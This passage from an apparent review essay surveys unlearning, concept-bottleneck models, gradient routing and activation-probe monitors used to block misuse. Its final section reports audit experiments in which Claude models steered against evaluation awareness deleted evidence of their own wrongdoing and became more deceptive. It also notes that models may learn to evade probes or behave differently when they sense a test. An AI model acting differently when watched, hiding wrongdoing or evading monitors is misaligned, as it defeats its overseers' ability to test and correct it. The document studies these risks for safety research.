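Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. This finding is actionable in Orgad and colleagues' sense, because it would give a company about to release an unlearned model a reason to stop. However, the study didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack, and it covered public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. It also doesn't show that the other nine models lost the knowledge, since they may have kept it in a form that this measure misses.

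The benchmark may favour methods that hide knowledge over methods that remove it. Knowledge of cyberattacks is entangled with ordinary knowledge of computers, so a method that removed it would probably damage some of the ordinary knowledge too, and so score lower. A method that adds noise only when the topic comes up avoids this penalty. Researchers who choose methods by benchmark score would then tend to select the ones that hide knowledge best.

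### Leaving the knowledge out

The black-box alternative is to remove hazardous documents from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns what they contain. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues for filtering in models whose weights anyone can download, and claims that it resists tampering. This is plausible because someone tampering with a filtered model would have to supply the missing knowledge, rather than just recover knowledge that had been suppressed.

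Filtering has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. A developer who later discovers a missed topic would have to train again or fall back on unlearning. Filters also make mistakes, and dropping too many documents could make the model worse at legitimate biology. Shone and Dunlap suggest keeping dangerous knowledge separate right from the start of training, which would require a model with removable parts.

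### What each method can promise

A developer who edits one fact with ROME can expect the model to change its answer to a direct question about that fact and to close paraphrases of the question. But the model may not infer the right consequences of the new fact, and later fine-tuning may undo the edit, since it can change the same weights.

Unlearning, too, has so far mostly changed a model's answers rather than removed the knowledge behind them. CRISP may do more, since it targets features for the subject itself, but multiple-choice accuracy can't establish that. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* notes that people can often recover knowledge a model seemed to have lost, and studies the problem in a two-layer network small enough for researchers to read the knowledge directly from its weights. Nobody can yet do this for a large model. A company that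 controls access to its model may be content with changed answers, because it also controls any further training. If a company publishes the weights, unlearning that leaves the knowledge in place is weak protection.

Only filtering the training data gives a developer good grounds to say that the knowledge was never in the weights, provided the filter caught the relevant documents. Even then, a capable model can read the missing material in a user's prompt or find it with a search tool, and may reason from it as well as a model that learned it in training.

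## Does building a model to be interpretable make it easier to control?

To steer or edit a finished model, developers first have to find where it represents the concept they want to change, and they may misidentify it. They can avoid this search by specifying the concepts before training and making the model's answers depend on them. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues for this approach, claiming that reverse-engineering has produced plausible explanations but no models that people can reliably steer. Adebayo is chief executive of Guide Labs, which builds such models, so the company has a stake in the argument.

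### Correcting one concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it its present name. The first part of the network, g, turns an input x into scores for concepts that people have chosen. The second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

concepts = g(x)

answer = f(concepts)

One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were ones radiologists already use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and radiologists had labelled them in the training images.

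Suppose f is the formula 0.8 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs. The model scores an x-ray 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, so it predicts a grade of 1.8. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and changes that score to 0. The prediction falls to 0.8, and she can trace the drop to the score she changed.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the recorded labels. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Before any correction, their best bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the x-rays (an error of 0.418 against 0.441) but somewhat less accurate at identifying 200 species of bird (19.9% wrong against 17.5%).

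Training models to predict the concepts also made the concepts easier to read. Linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier got 9% of attributes such as wing colour wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong.

### Scores that carry more than their names

The radiologist's correction works only if the spur score measures spurs. A score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites three earlier studies that found leakage.

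Suppose older patients tend to have worse arthritis, and age is not on the list of concepts. If g and f are trained together, g can give older patients a narrowing score of 1.1 and younger ones 1.0 for the same joint, and f can learn to use the difference. The radiologist sees "slight narrowing" in both cases. When she replaces 1.1 with the true value of 1, she also removes the information about age, and the prediction may get worse.

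In one of Koh and colleagues' models, replacing the predicted concept scores with the true ones slightly increased the error. They had trained both parts of that model together and given little weight to predicting the concepts correctly. Training f on the true concept labels avoids this problem, because those labels carry no hidden information. On the x-rays, this did better than the other training methods when all ten concepts were corrected and slightly worse when none were.

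### A language model with named concepts

Ten concepts may be enough to grade a knee, but no short list covers everything a chatbot writes about. In 2025, Sun and colleagues built concept bottlenecks into language models, using concepts that ChatGPT generated for tasks such as sorting news stories. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) consider such lists far too narrow for training a general model. Their technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs first released in February 2026.

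Guide Labs used language models to tag a sample of its training text, grouped the tags into 33,732 named concepts, and trained a small model to label the rest. To check that the concepts were meaningful, the researchers showed nine people the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. The participants recognised a concept in 55% of their answers and judged the words incoherent in 17%.

After the last transformer layer, Steerling splits the activation h into three parts:

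h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + leftover

Each concept has its own learned direction, and its score determines how much of that direction the model adds. The model learns the unnamed concepts itself, and there are three times as many of them as named ones. Because the final step is linear, the score of every possible next word is also a sum of three contributions, and a developer can list the concepts that contributed most.

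The leftover is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three parts always add up to h, and the breakdown's usefulness depends on how large each part is. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to the output, or 89.3% after training on instructions. But this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. If a word gets 1 point from named concepts, 8 from unnamed ones and 1 from the leftover, the measure gives 90%, even though most of the contribution came from unnamed concepts.

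A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the related worry that training the scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the named concepts driving its decisions. The named concepts do enter the sum, which partly addresses this worry, but they may have little effect or carry information beyond what their names suggest. Early in training, the researchers often replaced the model's own scores with the true labels to limit leakage. They phased this out later because a model in use has no labels to rely on.

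They also penalise overlap between the named and unnamed parts, because if flattery is represented in both, turning down the named concept leaves the other copy in place. The overlap measure fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during a second stage of training, then rose to 2.86 when Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) announced in June that this instruction-trained version powers Clarity, which the company offers as an invitation-only research preview. Users can trace an output to parts of the prompt, to concepts and to training data. The training-data trace is a search for similar passages, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused the output.

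### Does it steer better?

To steer Steerling, the researchers add a concept's direction to the residual stream, as with any steering vector. But this direction is already part of the model's weights, so they don't have to estimate it from contrasting prompts. The concepts' names are also fixed before training, so a developer who retrains the model doesn't have to search for its concepts again.

This did not work well at first. At the end of the main training run, about a third of the concepts tested never became active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had never met an added concept direction during training and had no reason to respond to one. They then included short phases in which they added a concept's direction and trained the model to activate the concept and use words typical of it. A language model graded the results from 0 to 2, and the combined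 score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

| Version and method | Concept present | Quality of text | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| First version, prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First version, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After steering practice, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Even after practice, steering scored about the same as a plain prompt had on the earlier version. That prompt gave only the concept's name and description to a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Some of the improvement came from better training data, but in a smaller controlled run, practice itself raised the score from 1.09 to 1.19 and left general accuracy about the same. These figures can't be compared with those from AxBench, which combined the grades for each answer before averaging.

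The test covers adding a concept, but our developer wants to remove one. For removal, the researchers also lower the scores of words that point along the concept's direction. They leave other words alone because simply subtracting the concept of academic publishing had the odd effect of making words such as "breakpoints" more likely. If the library has no concept for flattery, the developer has to search for one among the unnamed concepts, which the design was meant to avoid.

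*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Steerling independently of its developer. The researchers gave it short descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent help. It caught 47 of the 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. The researchers then picked the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between caught and missed cases and set them to various levels. The best setting corrected 17 of the missed cases but lost 25 of the 47 it had caught. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29, a difference that could easily be chance.

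The best setting turned off the danger-related concepts. If those concepts meant what the method assumed, turning them off should have made the model miss more cases.

The same team steered Qwen 2.5 7B, which wasn't built to be interpretable, with a direction they had found after training. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 cases the model had missed and made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. That is a poor repair, but much better than they achieved with the built-in concepts.

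The test has weaknesses as an evaluation of Steerling. Basu and colleagues overwrote concept scores, while Guide Labs recommends adding directions in earlier layers. They chose concepts by how active they were, whereas a person using the model would choose them by name. They also describe the whole concept library as medical, but Guide Labs counts only 8% of it as medical, so it may lack the right concepts for the task. Finally, they used an early release that predates the version that runs Clarity.

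Neither study compares two models with the same data and training, one steered through built-in concepts and the other through directions found after training. That comparison would settle the question. Madsen and colleagues trained matched models with and without the concepts, but they compared how well the models predict text, not how well they can be steered.

### What the design costs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that inherently interpretable models had progressed, but that it saw "no signs" that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models. The team gave no figures, and it wrote this before Steerling.

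The designers reply in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a web summary of the technical report, that the cost is a fixed offset that doesn't grow with the model. They also compare Steerling with open models of similar size. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction training and on six, partly different ones after it:

| Model | Training compute | Before | After |
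|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Guide Labs stresses that Steerling comes within about 10% of its rivals' average before instruction training. LLaDA is the most informative comparison because it and Steerling are both diffusion models, which write by filling in masked words instead of always adding the next one. LLaDA used about twice the compute and leads by 10 points before instruction training and 21 after. But the models were also trained on different data, and Guide Labs admits that its own contained too little mathematics and code, so these gaps don't measure how much the concepts reduce performance.

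The matched models are better evidence. Guide Labs trained ordinary and diffusion models of many sizes, with and without the concept parts, over a thousandfold range of compute. These parts take up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and 4% of Steerling. The company projects that they would take up less than 1% of a frontier model if the list of concepts stayed the same length.

The gap between the curves narrows as the models get larger, though, probably because the concepts take up so much of the smallest ones, as Madsen and colleagues say. Extrapolating the fits implies that very large models would predict text better with the concepts than without, but the fits are too uncertain to support that conclusion. Steerling's loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models. The company made all these measurements itself.

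I would put more weight on the researchers' decision to keep the leftover. In a trial at 1 billion parameters, they removed it, which forced everything through the concepts, as Koh and colleagues' design does. The model lost so much ability that they put the leftover back.

This supports Google DeepMind's doubt about strict bottlenecks. Steerling's looser version looks workable, but partly because it makes only the last step interpretable. The layers that compute h are as opaque as in any other transformer, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. To use it, a frontier developer would also have to label its training text and train a new model from scratch.

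### Confining a skill to removable weights

A developer who only wants to be able to switch something off doesn't need names for everything else. Cloud and colleagues proposed a method for this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They decide before training which part of the network will learn from which data. In the simplest case, each example z comes with a mask m, which is 1 for the parts it may change and 0 for the rest:

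change to a part = −(learning rate) × m(z) × gradient

Suppose a company reserves some neurons for virology. When the model trains on a virology paper, the gradient would change a general weight by 0.3 and a reserved weight by 0.5. A mask sets the first change to zero and keeps the second. The general weights still help process the paper, because the mask blocks only their learning and doesn't alter the activations. After training, the company can delete the reserved neurons and publish the remaining model, while keeping the full model for approved laboratories. With unlearning, by contrast, the company would have to find knowledge already spread through the weights.

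The mask controls which weights the labelled examples can change, but it can't guarantee that the knowledge to be removed ends up only in the reserved neurons. If the company fails to label a virology paper, that paper trains the general weights like any other text. The general weights also learn ordinary biology, from which the model may be able to work out some of what was removed. And if the rest of the network comes to depend on the reserved neurons, deleting them will damage other abilities.

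The black-box alternative is to filter the virology papers out before training, which has the same problem with missed documents. Routing is worth its extra complexity only if it gives the company both versions from one training run or copes better with labelling mistakes. A fair test would be to train a second model on data filtered using the same imperfect labels, then compare how well each model performs on virology and on everything else, and how quickly further training restores its performance on virology.

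Routing whole transcripts to remove flattery would have the same drawback as filtering them, because the model would also lose the support agents' product knowledge. Masks can also apply to single tokens, so our developer could route only the flattering phrases. But she would need labels for those phrases, and with those labels she could simply cut the phrases from the transcripts.

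## When do probes earn a place in deployed systems?

The methods so far act on the model or its training. The last of the six places to act is the system around the model, which uses a probe's score to release an answer, block it or send it to a slower, more accurate check.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. A classifier that reads text is usually a language model itself, so it has to process the whole conversation again, while a probe uses activations that the main model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the difference for two of Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times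 as many.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Because harmful requests are rare, a low-compute probe that blocks answers by itself can block many harmless requests. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe flags 5% of all traffic, including 95 of the harmful requests. Blocking everything flagged would stop about 50,000 requests, only 95 of them harmful. In a cascade, the system instead passes the flagged 5% to a text classifier, which makes the final decision.

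Let the text classifier cost 30% as much as serving the model, and the probe 0.1%. Running the classifier on everything adds 30% to the bill. The cascade adds

0.1% + 5% × 30% = 1.6%

The saving has a price in recall, the share of harmful requests that a check catches. This cascade blocks a harmful request only if both checks catch it. With recalls of 95% for the probe and 98% for the classifier, and errors that are independent of each other, the combined recall is

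0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%

Combined recall depends little on whether the two checks miss requests independently. It is 93% if they never miss the same request, and 95% if the probe also misses every request the classifier misses. In either case the cascade catches less than the classifier would alone. The developer can recover some of the loss by lowering the probe's threshold, since a false alarm from the probe only sends the request to the classifier. If passing on 10% of traffic raised the probe's recall to 99%, the combined recall would be 97.0% and the cost 3.1%.

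### One bad passage in a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The probes read one layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only while the model processes the user's input. The system can therefore act before the model writes anything, but it can't take the model's answer into account.

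A probe gives a score for every token, and the system needs one score for the whole request, which can be a million tokens long. Averaging works badly. If 990 harmless tokens score −1 and 10 harmful ones score 9, the average is −0.9, and the request looks harmless. Taking the highest single score would catch the passage, but it would also flag a harmless text in which one token happened to score 9. The researchers' preferred probe uses a short window:

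score = highest value, over all windows of 10 tokens, of (Σ αv / Σ α)

Here v is a token's score and α is its learned weight. With equal weights, the harmful passage still scores 9, while a single 9 among nine scores of −1 averages to 0. The real probe uses ten sets of weights and first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it is more complex than the linear probes described earlier.

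The rivals were three Gemini models, each with a prompt asking whether the request was harmful. These are the error rates on test data:

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, ordinary long requests | Missed harmful short requests | Missed harmful long requests | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
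| Probe using highest single scores | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Probe using best window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 2.21% |

The weighted error in the last column also covers other tests, and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request. By this measure, the window probe did somewhat worse than Flash and Pro but better than Flash Lite, and it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. It was trained on only 3,175 examples, all short. An attention probe also trained on long texts had a weighted error of 2.38%, but cost 22 times as much to train.

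Results on particular types of input differed much more than the average suggests. The window probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate short questions about security, compared with 14.1% for Flash, and missed fewer known jailbreaks (2.4% against 8.7%). But when another model had rewritten harmful requests to disguise them, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash 20.7%. The probe also missed about twice as many conversations that turned harmful gradually as Flash did. A probe trained on a few thousand examples seems more easily misled by unfamiliar wording than a large model that can read the request.

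Google DeepMind's cascade allows requests that score below a lower threshold, blocks those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Unlike the cascade in the worked example, it can block a harmful request that the language model would have allowed, so its recall can exceed the language model's. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, not live use.

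### Watching an answer as the model writes it

Anthropic's system is designed to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe uses activations from every layer of the model and scores the answer as well as the request, so the system can stop an answer partway through. In tests on recorded conversations, probes that used fewer layers let more harmful answers through.

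To keep one odd token from stopping an answer, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, they keep a running average:

new average = a × latest score + (1 − a) × old average

The constant a sets how quickly the system forgets earlier tokens. This needs only one stored number, however long the conversation.

Such a probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by e raised to the token's smoothed score. Tokens with low scores then count for very little, so the probe can score the opening as harmless in both conversations. The weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere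 in a harmless conversation.

The researchers compared this probe with two text classifiers they had fine-tuned for the task, a harder test than comparing it with prompted models. They used about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract harmful answers, and set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe beat the smaller classifier and nearly matched the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more legitimate scientific requests.

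Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller text classifier's scores did. This is good evidence that the activations contributed something the text classifiers had missed, rather than just giving the same answer with less compute. The researchers chose the best weights for the average using the test data, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did almost as well.

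In the production system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and the probe forwarded about 5.5% of it. The table compares the system with three that used only text classifiers. A "serious weakness" is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

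| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The probe accounts for much of the reduction in compute. A cascade without a probe had already cut compute from 150 to 27.8, partly through a newer classifier and better engineering, and the final system cut it by another factor of eight. Anthropic's original system, published in 2025, added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. If the system in the first row of the table used about as much compute as the original, the new system adds roughly 0.8%.

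The other two columns support weaker conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the new system refused far less traffic than the original (0.05% against 0.38%), but the two text-only systems in the middle rows refused even less. The new system's lower rate of serious weaknesses rests on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts. At the text-only cascade's rate, we would expect about 1.7 discoveries, so finding one is weak evidence that the new system is safer. It does suggest that the new, cheaper system is not much worse, which matters most to a company deciding whether to adopt it.

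By October 2026 OpenAI was also using activation probes as a first screen.

The case for probes is less clear for a smaller developer. If our developer's chatbot handles a few thousand conversations a day, a text classifier for flattery may cost so little that a probe isn't worth building. She could also keep the same classifier when she changed the model, whereas she would have to check a probe, and probably retrain it, because it is fitted to one model's activations.

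Both companies were trying to catch malicious users. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) points out that neither addressed the risk of a model learning to evade a probe during reinforcement learning, which is a known problem when probes are used as rewards.

### Do more elaborate readouts do better?

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in user prompts, then tested them on prompts unlike the training data. Probes on SAE features did worse than linear probes on raw activations, which worked very well and took little compute. SAE probes were worth testing because, if one feature already represents harmful intent, a probe that reads only a few features should need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The comparison was among the results that led the team to cut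 back its SAE research.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, training probes on Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the SAE probes, they chose the features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

The researchers compared methods by imitating how a practitioner would choose a probe. For each task, they trained several ordinary probes, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the candidates, which should improve the average result if SAEs help. With plenty of data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder, using as few as two training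 examples or making up to 95% of the examples belong to one class. Adding SAE probes still didn't improve the average. In separate comparisons with a single ordinary probe, SAE probes also failed to help when up to half the labels were wrong, and did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs misled the researchers several times, and that the advantage disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

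The likely reason is that an SAE computes its features from the same activation that an ordinary probe reads, so it can rearrange or lose information but can't add any. A linear probe needs only one direction, which the labels help it find. An SAE, trained without labels, may split the concept between several features or have no feature for it. In the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE probes improved when they could use more features and when the SAE kept more of them active at once. This suggests that sparsity, which was meant to help, was discarding useful information.

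SAE features do have the advantage that people can read their labels. In one task, a probe had to recognise the phrase "living room" in a different language from the one it was trained on. Its eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for scientific equipment. When the researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the highest-ranked, the probe did somewhat better on the test sentences.

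Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, got better results from SAEs. Working at OpenAI, they compared four ways of using GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews:

- They asked the model directly and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No".
- They trained an ordinary probe on the last token of the text.
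- They added a question, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trained a probe on the last token after it. They call this prompted probing.
- They recorded the highest activity of each SAE feature anywhere in the text, and trained a probe on the 1,000 most useful features.

Asking the model was a strong baseline and needed no labelled examples. With enough examples, the probes could beat it, by a wide margin for false answers. Prompted probing generally needed the fewest examples and also performed well when trained on English and tested on other languages. The SAE probe usually beat the ordinary probe on familiar data but transferred poorly to other languages. Combining the SAE with the added question improved results only slightly further.

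The two better methods may both work because they gather evidence from the whole passage. Evidence of harassment can be scattered over a long text, and the last token may carry little of it. Adding a question at the end leads the model to gather the relevant information there. Taking each SAE feature's highest activation gathers it without running the model again, which works because most features stay at zero until their subject comes up. The same step did not help with raw activations, where a single number isn't tied to a subject in this way. For film reviews, the final token already carried most of the signal, and the SAE probe did worse than the ordinary one when there were few examples.

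Part of the SAE's advantage may therefore come from reading the whole text while the ordinary probe read one token. Google DeepMind's later probes read every token without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs seemed to have an advantage when they used several tokens, but lost it once ordinary probes could use several tokens too.

Prompted probing loses some of probing's compute savings, because the model has to process the passage again with the question. If the question comes only at the end, one pass over the passage can serve many questions, and this worked almost as well as putting the question at both the start and the end. But Tillman and Mossing warn that a future model that had learned to hide that its outputs were unsafe might do so when it detects the question, a cue that an ordinary probe doesn't give.

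They didn't compare any of these methods with a fine-tuned text classifier, the usual choice when labelled data is available. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best results for harassment and violence. They also put little effort into wording the direct question and didn't let the model reason before answering, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

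### A probe on someone else's model

A company that rents its main model through an API can run a smaller open model alongside it and probe that instead, as Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. For privacy reasons, the developers could train only on invented English and Japanese messages, but the system had to work on real ones.

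Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to label every token. Classifiers that used SAE features found more of the personal data than those that used raw activations, and the difference was largest on real messages. Smith and Kantamneni found the opposite. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including a bigger gap between training and real data, an SAE with fewer features, and the need to label individual tokens instead of whole texts. The amount of Japanese may also have mattered, because SAE probes did not do better on English alone. No one has tested each of these explanations separately, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability tools.

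The SAE probe found personal data much more accurately than the same Llama model did when prompted, with an F1 score of 96% against 51%. (F1 combines recall with the share of flagged items that are correct.) Larger models did about as well as the probe when prompted, but Goodfire says they cost from 10 times as much (GPT-5 Mini) to 500 times as much (Claude Opus 4.1). Its customer page gives the range as 15 to 500 times. This probe adds the cost of running Llama in addition to the main model, whereas the probes at Google and Anthropic were nearly free.

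On this one task, a fine-tuned black-box text classifier was at least as accurate as the SAE probe. Goodfire trained DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama, on the same synthetic data. DeBERTa matched the probe at marking the exact extent of each item, and did better when marking at least half of an item was enough.

Rakuten deployed the SAE probe anyway. Goodfire argues that probes are worth using when a company has many things to check for. Once Llama is running, another probe adds almost no computation and leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas teaching DeBERTa a new category could make it worse at the old ones. That makes sense for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but one that only needs to find phone numbers and addresses would do better to fine-tune the small DeBERTa classifier.

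## Does looking inside help developers find what to fix?

A probe in a deployed system has to score every message using very little computation, but an auditor who examines a model before release can spend hours on a single conversation. Her findings may lead the company to change the training data, the tests or the release, so a method that is far too slow for live use can still be useful in an audit.

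### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested the model on 100 artificial scenarios that each gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, the model did not misbehave in any of them. But in more than 80% of its answers, it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. This made the result hard to interpret, because the model might behave worse when it believed the consequences were real.

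The researchers wanted to rerun the same scenarios with less of this evaluation awareness. They chose fourteen vectors that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, and four of those had become more active on such tests during training, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content". The other four vectors came from pairs of short prompts. For instance, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the one at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They then steered against one vector at a time, at every token.

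All fourteen vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave. The rate was between 0 and 5% of scenarios for most vectors, and 8–9% at the highest. In one scenario, an AI assistant has been leaking its company's techniques to students, and a maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, but when the researchers steered against a vector for "undergoing testing", it finished its routine tasks and deleted the files. Its normal answer did not mention a test, which suggests that evaluation awareness can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its text.

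### Less suspicion, or a damaged model?

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can impair it, so the researchers also steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of testing less and produced no misbehaviour. This is a good control for the chosen features but a weaker one for the vectors made from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not match the random features to those vectors in length.

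They also used a classifier to discard garbled answers, but a model can reason badly in fluent sentences. When the steered model deleted the files, it didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action without considering the ethics, or may have weakened its reasoning. A vector could also combine evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave well, in which case subtracting it would remove both. The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

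The 8–9% figure is the highest of fourteen results, so it probably overstates the effect somewhat. The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the number of misaligned answers from zero to one or a few. In a test about financial crime, the number stayed at zero. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and more than 40% of the sabotage ones. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain part of Sonnet 4.5's good score, but the model had probably improved in other ways too.

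In another check, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 without steering it and looked at those that didn't mention a test. The activity of the chosen features predicted which of these answers were misaligned only slightly better than chance, so most of the variation in the model's behaviour must have had other causes.

### Could a prompt have done this?

Telling the model that the scenario is real may only make it more suspicious. Testers can instead make the scenario more convincing, but if the model then behaves differently, the new details may be the cause. With steering, they can compare answers to exactly the same scenario.

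The researchers also used a method that requires only the output scores of two versions of a model. For each possible next token, they computed

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

With Sonnet 4.5 as the new model and Sonnet 4 as the old one, a positive α exaggerates whatever changed between them. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, and earlier in its answers. This is evidence that evaluation awareness grew between the two models, and it doesn't depend on interpreting activations. But it can't show how the model would behave with less evaluation awareness.

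Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The company concluded that it needed more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release. In its account of the steering experiments, Anthropic mentions no retraining or delay as a result. The finding was useful because it changed how much the company trusted a test score, but it didn't repair the model.

### The same check on later models

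Steering Claude Opus 4.6 against evaluation awareness made it somewhat more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, but had little effect on other tests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest, or checking whether it is being tested might be one of the ways it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be very hard to find out which is right. One way would be to steer the model on recorded misuse attempts by real users, which are not tests.

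*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar pattern. Steering made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, and the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. White-box methods detected evaluation awareness in about 29% of audit conversations. The summary suggests that the rest are a more reliable guide to the model's behaviour, which is true only if the methods rarely miss evaluation awareness.

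By April 2026 the analysis had become routine. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 that month even though suppressing its evaluation awareness had made it noticeably more deceptive. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimated evaluation awareness in the next model. It also objects that the models grading the tests were mostly Claude models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some of the system card's conclusions are too confident, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

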